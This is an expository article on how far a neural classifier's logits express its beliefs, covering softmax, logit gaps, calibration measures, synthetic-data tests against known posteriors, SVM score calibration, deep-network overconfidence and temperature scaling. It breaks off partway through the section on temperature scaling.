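# How Far a Classifier's Logits Express Its Beliefs: Order, Raw Values and Calibration

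## What logits are, and what reading them as beliefs requires

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class it can choose from. The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and many applications use nothing else, but the other logits also look informative. If a photograph of a husky produces a high logit for "husky", a slightly lower one for "wolf" and a very low one for "lorry", someone might infer that the network believes the photograph shows a husky, thinks it could show a wolf and has more or less ruled out a lorry.

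In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) wrote that the way a network ranks its logits tells us something about its "belief" as to which class is correct, while the exact values "may be less meaningful". They wanted to write safety requirements for classifiers, and on this view sensible requirements specify which logits must exceed which others. They distrusted the values because networks are only approximate, because logits are not typically calibrated to anything, and because one can scale all of a network's logits without changing its behaviour as a classifier.

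Testing the claim takes some vocabulary first, since "order", "value" and "belief" each cover more than one thing.

### From logits to probabilities

The statistician Joseph Berkson introduced the word "logit" in 1944 for the logarithm of the odds. An event with probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$ and logit $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a probability of 0.5 has logit 0, a probability of 0.9 has logit 2.2 and a probability of 0.1 has logit −2.2. Machine learning took the word over and loosened it. In a network with several classes, a logit is whatever raw score the last layer produces for a class, before the softmax function turns the list of scores into probabilities. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, softmax gives class $i$ the probability

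$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores sum to one. On any one input, a class with a larger logit always gets a larger probability, so softmax preserves the class order, which is the ranking of the classes on that input. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 2, 1 and −1. The table shows how adding 10 to each logit affects the probabilities, and how doubling each logit does.

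| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Gap between first and second class |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −1 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 1 |
| 12, 11, 9 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 1 |
| 4, 2, −2 | 0.879, 0.119, 0.002 | 2 |

Adding 10 does nothing. Doubling leaves the class order alone but makes the classifier look a good deal surer of itself. Both facts follow from dividing one softmax probability by another, because the long sum in the denominator cancels:

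$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j.$$

The difference between two logits, the logit gap, is therefore the model's log-odds between those two classes. A gap of 1 makes the first class $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as probable as the second, and a gap of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as probable. Adding the same constant, called the offset, to all of an input's logits leaves every gap unchanged, so a single logit doesn't determine a probability. In a three-class model, a class with a logit of 12 has a probability near 1 if the other two logits are much lower, but only one third if they are also 12.

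A classifier with only two classes often has a single output $z$, which a sigmoid function converts into the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$ of the positive class. This output has no free offset because it is already the difference between two logits, as if the other class's logit were fixed at zero. It is the model's log-odds for the positive class, which is what Berkson originally meant by "logit". An output of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and adding 10 to the output raises the probability to 0.999994.

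The claim that "the exact values are less meaningful" combines two objections of very different strength. The first concerns the offset, which has no effect on the probabilities. The second concerns the gaps between logits, which contain everything the probabilities contain but whose scale might be wrong. Leino and colleagues are right that multiplying every logit by the same positive constant leaves the predicted class unchanged, but that doesn't make the scale arbitrary, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends on it. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. In the example above, doubling the logits lowers the loss by 0.22 when the first class is correct and raises it by 0.78 when the second is. If one of those two classes must be correct, doubling lowers the average loss only when the first is correct more than 78 percent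 of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard general result that the expected loss is at its minimum exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, though whether training gets close to that minimum is an empirical question.

### Ranking classes and ranking inputs

A clinic that wants a doctor to look again at the hundred least certain scans needs the input order, which ranks different inputs by how confident the classifier is on each. The class order on each scan doesn't provide this ranking, and the claim about order and belief doesn't extend to input order.

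The order of classes within each input can stay the same while the order of inputs by confidence changes. Multiplying each input's logits by a different positive number preserves every class order but can put the confidences in almost any order. With three or more classes, even multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can reorder the inputs. For example, an image with logits 2, 1 and −1 has a confidence of 0.705, and one with logits 1.5, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.691. Doubling all the logits raises these to 0.879 and 0.909, so the second image now ranks higher. At larger scales, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, which is wider for the second image. With two classes, a common multiplier can't reorder the inputs, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits and every gap grows or shrinks by the same factor.

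Another reason raw logits are risky for comparing inputs is that each input can have its own offset. An image with logits 12, 12, 12 has a higher top logit than one with logits 2, 1, −1, but a much lower confidence.

### Calibration

Neither order is enough to tell whether a confidence of 0.8 deserves the number. For that, the stated probabilities have to agree with observed frequencies, which is what calibration means. Guo and colleagues give the simplest case: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration in their sense requires, for every confidence level $p$,

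$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, or 53 percent of them, so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration can't be judged from a single forecast, so one dry day after an 80 percent forecast doesn't show that the forecast was too high, although a long run of such days can show that 80 percent forecasts are too high in general.

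A plot of the 1920 table, with stated probability along one axis and observed frequency along the other, is a reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. To get one number out of the diagram, researchers usually compute the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the differences with weights for the number of predictions in the bin:

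$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

If half of the predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other half have 0.65 and 0.60, the ECE is 0.075.

ECE is convenient, but it can miss errors because opposite errors inside one bin can cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. For example, a bin might hold fifty predictions at 0.62, of which 72 percent are correct, and fifty at 0.78, of which 68 percent are correct. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the classifier is underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second, and ranks them in the wrong order. ECE also depends on the number of bins. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a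 broad multiple-choice test, changed by up to about 13 percent in relative terms between ten bins and twenty. The model reported these confidences on a scale from 0 to 100, and they clustered at a few values such as 95 and 100, which makes the ECE unusually sensitive to the choice of bins.

The definition by Guo and colleagues covers only the top class. Full calibration, also called multiclass calibration, requires that among all inputs given the same full list of probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, if a classifier predicts 70 percent setosa, 10 percent versicolor and 20 percent virginica for a group of iris flowers, the group should contain the three species in those proportions. Classwise calibration checks each class separately against all the rest. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) ranks top-class calibration as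 the weakest of the three, classwise calibration as stronger and full calibration as the strongest. This ranking is a fair rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a classifier that passes the classwise test and fails the top-class one, because on 20 of its 40 cases it has a confidence of 0.4 but is correct only 7 times.

A classifier can have perfect top-class calibration and still misstate the probabilities of its other classes. Suppose it always gives its first choice 0.80, its second 0.15 and its third 0.05. Its first choice is correct 80 percent of the time, and whenever that choice is wrong, the third class is the true one. The third class is then correct 20 percent of the time, four times as often as stated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, warns that this can matter in safety-critical work,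 where the right action may depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. Full calibration is also much harder to check. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that telling a fully calibrated classifier from one that is far from it takes a number of samples exponential in the number of classes. That is infeasible for a classifier with a thousand classes, and a reported ECE usually measures only top-class calibration.

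Even full calibration does not guarantee that a classifier gives the posterior probability, the true probability of each class given the particular input. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a classifier gives six cases the same scores, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The true probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for two of the cases, and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for the other four. Among the six, the classes occur once, three times and twice, so a perfect recalibration would replace the scores with 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. These match the class frequencies in the group, but not the true probabilities for any single case. Similarly, a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated over the long run, but the forecasts don't help identify the wet days.

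### Comparative and numerical belief

The two halves of the claim about logits correspond to a distinction philosophers make between comparative and numerical belief. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* takes it from Rudolf Carnap, who separated concepts that compare, such as "warmer than", from concepts that measure, such as temperature. A person has a comparative belief if she is more confident of A than of B, even if she has no definite degree of confidence in either. A numerical belief, or credence, is a definite degree of confidence. The chapter also shows that a comparison can be too little information for a decision. In its example, someone holding one job offer learns that a better university has two candidates left and that she is the likelier choice. Whether she should turn down the offer depends on how much likelier she is, and a 51–49 split might not be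 enough.

Ibeling and colleagues, in *Probing the Quantitative–Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), trace the mathematics of comparative judgements back at least to work by Bruno de Finetti in 1937. An example from Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* applies closely to classifiers. A game-show contestant thinks a car is more likely to be behind door a than door b, and more likely behind b than c, and has no further opinions. This ranking doesn't settle whether the car is more likely to be behind a than behind one of the other two doors. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 fit the ranking and make a more likely than the other two combined, but 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 fit it equally well and make a less likely.

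Suppose a skin-lesion classifier has one benign class and three malignant ones, and on some image it gives the benign class a probability of 0.4 and each malignant class 0.2. Benign ranks first, but the malignant classes total 0.6, so by the classifier's own probabilities the lesion is probably malignant. If it instead gave benign 0.85 and each malignant class 0.05, the ranking would be the same, but the probability of malignancy would be 0.15. Only the gap between the benign logit and the malignant logits distinguishes the two cases. Three equally likely malignant classes are together more probable than the benign class when this gap is smaller than the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and in the first case it is 0.69.

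The ranking also depends on how the classes are divided. If we merged the three malignant classes into one, adding their probabilities, "malignant" would rank first. A rule about which single class must rank first can therefore be a poor substitute for a rule about malignancy.

Class order settles some comparisons between groups of classes. By one of de Finetti's axioms, if A is at least as probable as B, then "A or C" is at least as probable as "B or C", provided C excludes both. So the top two classes together are at least as probable as any other pair. But the order doesn't determine whether one likely class is more probable than several less likely ones combined.

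Comparing all possible groups without numbers would not be enough to fix this, because a complete ranking can obey de Finetti's axioms and still match no set of probabilities. De Finetti had conjectured the opposite, but Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five basic possibilities in 1959, which Konek retells. Their ranking puts d above "a or c", "b or c" above "a or d", and "a or e" above "c or d". If these are written as inequalities between probabilities and added up, "b or e" must be more probable than "a, c or d". Their ranking puts that last pair the other way round, yet it breaks none of the axioms. In 1964 Dana Scott supplied a stronger condition that does guarantee matching probabilities. Softmax output never runs into this difficulty, because any ranking of groups derived from it comes from actual probabilities, but such a ranking depends on the numbers.

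### Why an output need not be a belief

All this assumes that a classifier's output can count as a belief. Testing the claim about logits requires only a modest sense of the word, in which a classifier "believes" A more than B on some input if its output favours A over B. This sense doesn't require understanding or awareness. The reading is good to the extent that such preferences match what is true of the inputs. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) takes a similar approach. It grants that language models may not have beliefs in the sense that people do, then measures how far they show properties of systems that have them, such as logical consistency. A network has no degrees of confidence written inside it, but that isn't a serious objection, since people don't have numbers in their heads either. *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* compares that complaint to refusing to measure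 the temperature of a gas because molecules don't fly around with numbers pinned to their backs. The chapter leaves open what it takes to have an attitude, beyond being usefully representable as having it.

A harder objection is that the probabilities may be about the wrong thing. Language models assign probabilities to tokens, the words or fragments of words that could come next. Hofweber and colleagues point out in *Are language models rational?* (2024) that these probabilities concern the next token, "not the strength of belief". Keeling and Street add in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) that a credence attaches to a proposition, so inferring one from token probabilities requires a principle that connects the two. One candidate is to ask the model whether the proposition is true and add up the probabilities of every token that amounts to "yes". The gap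 is smaller for an image classifier, since its label "benign" plainly stands for the proposition that the image shows a benign lesion. But a gap remains because softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, even when the true answer isn't on the list.

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*, go further and drop the language of belief. They allow that a deep network's outputs can bear "some qualitative relation" to how plausible the classes are, but argue that one cannot reliably take them for a rational agent's degrees of belief. They would treat an output like the result of a diagnostic test. A doctor turns a positive flu test into a probability using statistics on patients whose condition is already known. The same procedure works for a classifier, given examples with known classes that were not used in training.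 This is close to calibration in practice, but it gives the order of the scores no special status. In the six cases from Silva Filho and colleagues, the classifier's top-ranked class, with a score of 0.6, was the true class only once.

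## Networks trained on data whose true probabilities are known

Nobody knows the true probability that the lesion in a particular photograph is malignant, so nobody can compare a classifier's logits with it. With synthetic data, a researcher who writes the rule that generates the examples can calculate the posterior probability of each class for any input, train a network on the examples and their labels, and compare its outputs with those probabilities. In theory, the two should match under good conditions, and the size of a logit gap should then be as meaningful as its sign.

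### Why the true probabilities minimise the loss

Take a single input $x$, and suppose that class $i$ is the correct one with probability $P_i$ whenever this input comes up. No class is impossible. The network gives the classes probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$. Cross-entropy charges $-\log q_i$ when class $i$ turns out to be correct, so the average loss on this input is

$$L(q) = -\sum_i P_i \log q_i.$$

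Now compare this with the loss from giving the true probabilities. Since $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$,

$$L(q) - L(P) = -\sum_i P_i \log\frac{q_i}{P_i} \;\ge\; -\sum_i P_i\left(\frac{q_i}{P_i} - 1\right) = 1 - \sum_i q_i = 0.$$

A network's average cross-entropy loss on an input is lowest when it gives the true probabilities. If one of two classes has a true probability of 0.7, the average loss is 0.61 for a network that gives it 0.7, 0.69 for one that gives it 0.5 and 0.76 for one that gives it 0.9. The total loss is the average of the losses on individual inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs, so a network that could set its output separately for every input would minimize it by giving the true probabilities for each one. Training needs only labels, because an input with a 0.7 probability of belonging to a class has that label 70 percent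 of the time.

When the loss is at its minimum, the gap $z_i - z_j$ equals $\log(P_i/P_j)$, the true log-odds between the two classes. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss. If one class is certain, the gap would have to be infinite, so on noiseless data a network can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between its logits.

The argument depends on several conditions. There must be enough data, because the proof concerns the expected loss, while training lowers the average loss on a sample. If each input occurs only once in the sample, the sample loss is lowest when the network gives every observed label a probability of 1, whatever the true probability was. The network must also be flexible enough to represent the posterior, and training must reach the minimum. *Dynamics to decision* (2026), a mathematical study of classifiers' decision boundaries, states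 both as assumptions. It also requires that inputs occur with positive density wherever the match is supposed to hold. An input that never occurs has no weight in the loss, so the proof puts no constraint on the logits there. Finally, the process that produces the data must stay the same after training, because the posterior belongs to that process.

### A worked example and a change in base rates

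Suppose the input is a single number. Examples of the positive class come from a normal distribution with mean $+1$ and variance 1, and examples of the negative class from one with mean $-1$ and variance 1. Write $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ for the base rates, or priors, of the two classes. By Bayes' rule the true log-odds of the positive class are

$$\frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2} + \log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-} = 2x + \log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}.$$

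With equal priors, an input of 1.5 has log-odds of 3, or a probability of about 95 percent. If positives are nine times as common as negatives, the second term adds $\ln 9$, about 2.2, which raises the log-odds to 5.2 and the probability to 99.4 percent.

The added term doesn't depend on $x$, so a change in base rates moves the log-odds of every input by the same amount. With more than two classes, each class's logit moves by the logarithm of the ratio of its new base rate to its old one. Unlike an offset shared by all classes, these constants differ between classes, so they change the probabilities.

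A shift in base rates can change the class order too. An input of $-1$ has log-odds of $-2$ at equal priors, so the negative class ranks first. With priors of 9 to 1 in favour of the positive class, the log-odds are 0.2 and the positive class ranks first. A network that had learned the equal-priors posterior perfectly would then put the classes in the wrong order on every input between about $-1.1$ and 0. It would still rank the inputs correctly by how likely they are to be positive, because the shift adds the same amount to every input's log-odds. But its ranking of inputs by confidence can be wrong. At equal priors, the correct confidence is slightly higher for an input of $-1.6$ than for one of 1.5, but after the shift it is 73 percent for the first and 99.4 percent for the second.

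The correction is easy if the new base rates are known. In *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, Richard and Lippmann (1991) recommend dividing each output by the class's share of the training data and multiplying by its share in use. Rescaling the results to sum to one then gives the same probabilities as adding the constants above to the logits. For example, if the network trained on equal numbers of both classes but positives make up only 1 percent of cases in use, the positive probability for the input of 1.5 falls from 95 percent to 17 percent. The new base rates can come from labels alone, such as word counts in text databases or disease rates from health statistics. In speech recognisers that combine outputs for parts of words, dividing by the training shares greatly reduced word errors.

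This correction works only if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Richard and Lippmann warn against the common practice of filling the training set with examples that the classifier often confuses, because those examples no longer reflect how inputs are distributed within their class, and no constant can correct for that.

### How close trained networks come

Richard and Lippmann also tested how well networks of their time approximated a known posterior. Each example was again a single number. In one task, three classes followed normal distributions of equal width. In the other, two classes each had a distribution with two humps, and the humps of the two classes alternated along the line, so the true probability of a class rose and fell more than once. They trained three kinds of network on 4,000 examples per class, including an ordinary one with a single hidden layer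 of 24 units. Wherever at least one class was common, the plotted outputs of all three followed the true probabilities well. The outputs also summed to nearly one in those regions, although the training did not require this.

The fit got worse when the researchers cut the data to 3,000 and then 1,000 examples per class, or the hidden layer to 12 and then 4 units. Switching between squared error and cross-entropy made little difference, which is consistent with their proof that the posterior minimises both. Accuracy was fairly sensitive to the training step size, so the good fits depended on careful tuning.

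All three kinds of network did worst where examples were rare. The ordinary network stayed closest to the true probabilities there, while a polynomial network behaved erratically. The outputs of a radial basis network, whose units respond only near fixed centres, fell towards zero whatever the true probability was. Such errors survive training because the loss is an average over examples, so a large error on a rare input adds almost nothing to it.

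Xie (2025), in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network*, repeated the exercise with softmax and cross-entropy, and found that a small change to the data made the fit worse after the same amount of training. In the easiest of three tasks, two equally common classes followed normal distributions with means 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. After 100 training steps, each on a small batch of examples, the network's output was almost identical to the posterior. Xie then widened the first class to a standard deviation of 2 and moved the second class's mean to 1. This made the narrow class more likely in the middle and the wide class more likely on both sides, so the posterior crossed 50 percent twice. The network still had visible errors after 100 steps and needed about 1,000 for a reasonable fit.

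For the hardest task, Xie changed only the narrow class's mean, moving it back to 3. The posterior has much the same shape as in the second task, but after 1,000 steps the network had found only the left crossing. After 10,000 steps its output was still far from the true posterior. Xie suggests that the cause is a lack of data on the right, and a calculation supports this. If the classes are equally common, the right crossing in the second task is at about 2.8, and some 5 percent of examples lie beyond it. In the third task it is at about 6.4, and only about 0.05 percent of examples lie beyond it. The wide class is more likely there, but a network that misses the crossing still ranks the narrow class first, so both its class order and its probabilities are wrong on those inputs.

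Smaller irregularities can appear even when the fit is good. In *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025), a 12-layer classifier trained on simulated data gave class probabilities similar to those from a conventional statistical calculation, but its outputs jittered as the input changed smoothly. Such jitter has little effect on a single probability, but it can reverse the ranking of two inputs whose true probabilities are close.

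*Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps* (2026) examines a network that decodes a quantum error-correcting code, inferring from a pattern of error signals how to interpret the stored information. For a small code, the exact posterior can be computed, and the study compared the network's logits with it on 57 million cases. The network was overconfident, but it had trained on a mixture of error rates and was tested at a single fixed rate. The exact posterior for the training mixture was overconfident on the test by roughly the same amount, so the network appears to have learned nearly the correct probabilities for its training data. For larger codes the exact calculation is impractical, so the study couldn't check whether the network remained as accurate.

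### Good calibration with the wrong probabilities

A classifier that isn't flexible enough can be well calibrated even when its probabilities are far from the true ones. In *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) generated 20,000 artificial documents from a model that let them compute each document's true probability of belonging to a topic. They trained logistic regression, which adds up one weight per word and passes the sum through a sigmoid. Its probabilities were off by 0.127 on average. Giving every document the topic's overall frequency, about 34 percent, would have produced an average error of 0.202, so the classifier removed little more than a third of that error. Yet its calibration was nearly perfect, with an error of 0.008 on their measure. Documents with similar scores belonged to the topic about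 as often as predicted, even though their true probabilities were quite different.

Nobody would have noticed the larger error with real documents. Gao and colleagues proved that when inputs almost never repeat, no test on a validation set can reliably distinguish a classifier that gives the true probabilities from one that is far off. For example, every document might have a 70 percent chance of being labelled "football", or each document's label might be fixed, with 70 percent of the labels being "football". With one label per document, samples from the two cases look alike. A classifier that always answers 0.7 is calibrated in both, but it is exactly right in the first case and wrong by 0.42 on average in the second. The match between logits and true log-odds can therefore be checked on synthetic data but usually not elsewhere. Calibration is still useful for decisions. Gao and colleagues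 also show that someone who has only a calibrated score does best to act as if it were the true probability.

### Other losses give scores other meanings

The link between logits and log-odds depends on the loss. Support vector machines (SVMs) separate two classes with a wide-margin boundary. They give each input a score $f$, whose sign is the prediction. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, the standard SVM minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yf)$. This loss is zero when the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Otherwise, it increases linearly as $yf$ decreases.

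The input-by-input argument works here as well. If the positive class has probability $\eta$ on some input, then for scores between $-1$ and 1 the expected hinge loss is

$$\eta(1-f) + (1-\eta)(1+f) = 1 + (1-2\eta)f.$$

The expected hinge loss is a straight line in $f$ between $-1$ and $+1$, so its lowest point is at $+1$ if $\eta$ is above one half and at $-1$ if it is below. Going further out doesn't reduce the loss. The ideal score therefore shows which class is more likely, but not by how much. If the hinge loss is squared, the minimum is at $f = 2\eta - 1$, so $\eta$ can be recovered from the ideal score.

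| True probability of the positive class | Ideal score, cross-entropy | Ideal score, squared hinge | Ideal score, hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |

The ideal hinge scores don't rank inputs either, since 55 percent and 99 percent tie.

Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, worked out when a convex loss allows someone to recover the probability from the score. A kink in the loss, like the one the hinge loss has at 1, prevents this because a single score can be the best choice for a whole range of probabilities. The kink also makes an SVM faster, because the SVM computes its score as a weighted sum over training examples and can discard those with zero weight. With the hinge loss, the share it must keep approaches twice the error rate of the best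 possible classifier as the training data grows, so if that classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time, the share approaches 10 percent. With the squared hinge loss, the SVM keeps essentially all the examples on which either class is possible.

Bartlett and Tewari proved that, for the losses they studied, an SVM can discard more training examples only if its scores determine a narrower range of probabilities. With a blend of two thirds hinge loss and one third squared hinge loss, for instance, the scores determine any probability between 1/4 and 3/4, but the SVM has to keep every example whose probability is in that range.

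### Turning SVM scores into probabilities

SVMs trained on limited data do not output only $+1$ and $-1$, and in practice their scores carry more information than the ideal ones would. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, made use of this by leaving the SVM as it was and fitting a sigmoid to its scores afterwards:

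$$P(y = 1 \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Af + B}}.$$

The method, now known as Platt scaling, treats $-(Af + B)$ as the log-odds, where $f$ is the raw score. The constants $A$ and $B$ are chosen to minimise cross-entropy on labelled examples. Correcting for a change in base rates alone would require adjusting only $B$. Platt chose the sigmoid after seeing that the scores within each class seemed to follow exponential curves, because applying Bayes' rule to two exponentials gives a sigmoid.

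The labelled examples should be ones the SVM did not train on. Training places some examples exactly on the margin, with a score of 1 on the correct side, and new examples won't show that pattern. Platt's remedy was to hold back some of the data, for example 30 percent, or to use cross-validation. He also replaced the targets 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme ones to avoid overfitting. With 100 positive examples, the positive target is 101/102, or about 0.99. The resulting probabilities were about as good as those from a similar classifier trained to maximize likelihood from the start, and the SVM could still discard most of its training examples. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, later corrected a bug in Platt's published procedure and gave a version that always converges.

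Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten kinds of classifier on eight two-class problems, including medical data, land cover and letter recognition. They trained each classifier on 4,000 cases, then used another 1,000 to fit Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing curve from scores to probabilities. Isotonic regression is more flexible but overfits more easily, and Platt scaling did better when fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 cases were available for calibration.

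Before any repair, SVMs and boosted trees gave too few probabilities near 0 and 1. This is unsurprising for SVMs, because the researchers had only rescaled their raw scores to the range from 0 to 1. After the repair, boosted trees, random forests and SVMs gave the best probabilities of the ten classifiers. Neither repair can move a lower-scored input above a higher-scored one, so these three must have ranked the inputs well even when their probabilities were poor. This supports trusting order over raw values when ranking inputs by their probability of being positive, but not when ranking the classes for a single input.

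The neural networks' reliability diagrams lay close to the diagonal on nearly all eight problems, and recalibrating the networks made their probabilities slightly worse. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that a network with a sigmoid output is much like a classifier with Platt scaling built in. The diagrams somewhat overstate how well calibrated the networks were, because for each problem the researchers showed the best calibrated of many versions. They also measure only calibration, and on real data nobody could check the probabilities for single inputs. Still, small networks trained on a few thousand examples gave probabilities that people could use without recalibration. Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the larger networks of 2017.

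## Image classifiers that were accurate but overconfident

In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet. Both sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.85 percent for LeNet and 16.53 percent for the ResNet.

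The researchers then measured ECE for a range of networks on six image and four text datasets, and most of the values fell between 4 and 10 percent. The table shows a selection, with the last column giving the ECE after temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one constant fitted on held-out data.

| Network | Data | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
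| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 200 bird species | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | Photographed house numbers | 0.44% | 0.17% |
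| Averaging network, 3 layers | Reuters news articles | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Relative to their error rates, the networks for the house numbers and the Reuters articles were about as badly calibrated as the rest. Their ECEs were lower, but they also made very few mistakes, with error rates of 1.98 and 2.97 percent. A classifier that is overconfident throughout can't have an ECE above its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100 percent.

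Guo and colleagues looked for causes by changing one feature of a network at a time, though they did not claim to have shown causation. On CIFAR-100, adding layers to a ResNet, or filters to each layer, tended to reduce its errors but raised its ECE substantially. Batch normalisation, which keeps the average and spread of a network's internal signals similar during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whatever the learning rate. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving the calibration of the 110-layer ResNet well after its accuracy had peaked. Choosing the weight decay that gave the best accuracy therefore meant accepting poorer calibration, and by 2017 many designers used little weight decay or none.

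### Why logits keep growing

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others widens, even after the prediction is correct. With two classes, a correct prediction with a logit gap of $g$ has a loss of $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, which is 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Devil is in the Margin* that training therefore keeps pushing the largest logit away from the others.

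Widening the gap can raise the loss on new images, where the network makes mistakes. Suppose the network is right 90 percent of the time and always has a gap of 2. Its loss is 0.127 on each correct prediction and 2.127 on each mistake, for an average of 0.327. At a gap of 4, the loss on a mistake is 4.018 and the average rises to 0.418. The average is lowest at a gap of $\log 9$, about 2.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 90 percent. But if the network makes no mistakes on its training images, the training loss keeps falling as the gap widens past 2.2.

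Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its cross-entropy on test images rose while its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent. Stopping when the cross-entropy was lowest would have given better probabilities but a less accurate classifier.

For a simple class of models, mathematicians know how fast the logits grow. Take a linear classifier with two classes, and suppose some setting of its weights gets every training example right, which makes the data separable. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if gradient descent trains this classifier on cross-entropy in small enough steps, its weights after $t$ steps are

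$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a fixed vector and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$. The vector $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that a support vector machine would choose, the one with the widest margin between the classes. The decision boundary therefore settles down while the logits grow without limit. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles $\log t$, and so roughly doubles the logits.

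The gap grows logarithmically because the loss flattens as the gap widens. At a large gap $g$ the slope of the loss is close to $-e^{-g}$, so each step widens the gap by an amount proportional to $e^{-g}$, and after $t$ steps the gap has grown like $\log t$. In this setting the data determine the direction of the weights, but the overall scale of the logits depends on how long training ran. This strongly supports Leino and colleagues' suspicion of raw values.

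However, the theorem covers only linear classifiers trained without weight decay, in the limit of long training, while real networks are nonlinear and train for a finite time. It doesn't predict how many mistakes a classifier will make on new data, which determines whether its large gaps are too large, or explain why batch normalisation makes a difference. Model size doesn't fully explain overconfidence either. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical results on logistic regression in which calibration doesn't consistently improve or worsen as the number of parameters grows.

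If growing gaps between logits cause the overconfidence, they can be limited during training. Label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 with a slightly lower value, is a common way to do this. Liu and colleagues showed that it acts roughly like a penalty that pulls all gaps towards zero. They proposed penalising only the part of a gap that exceeds a chosen margin, and reported that this improved calibration over earlier loss functions without reducing accuracy.

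### Dividing by a temperature

Temperature scaling leaves the trained network alone. Someone runs it on a set of labelled images that it did not train on and records the logits. They then look for the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on those images when the probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}.$$

They then divide the logits of every new image by the same $T$. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse.

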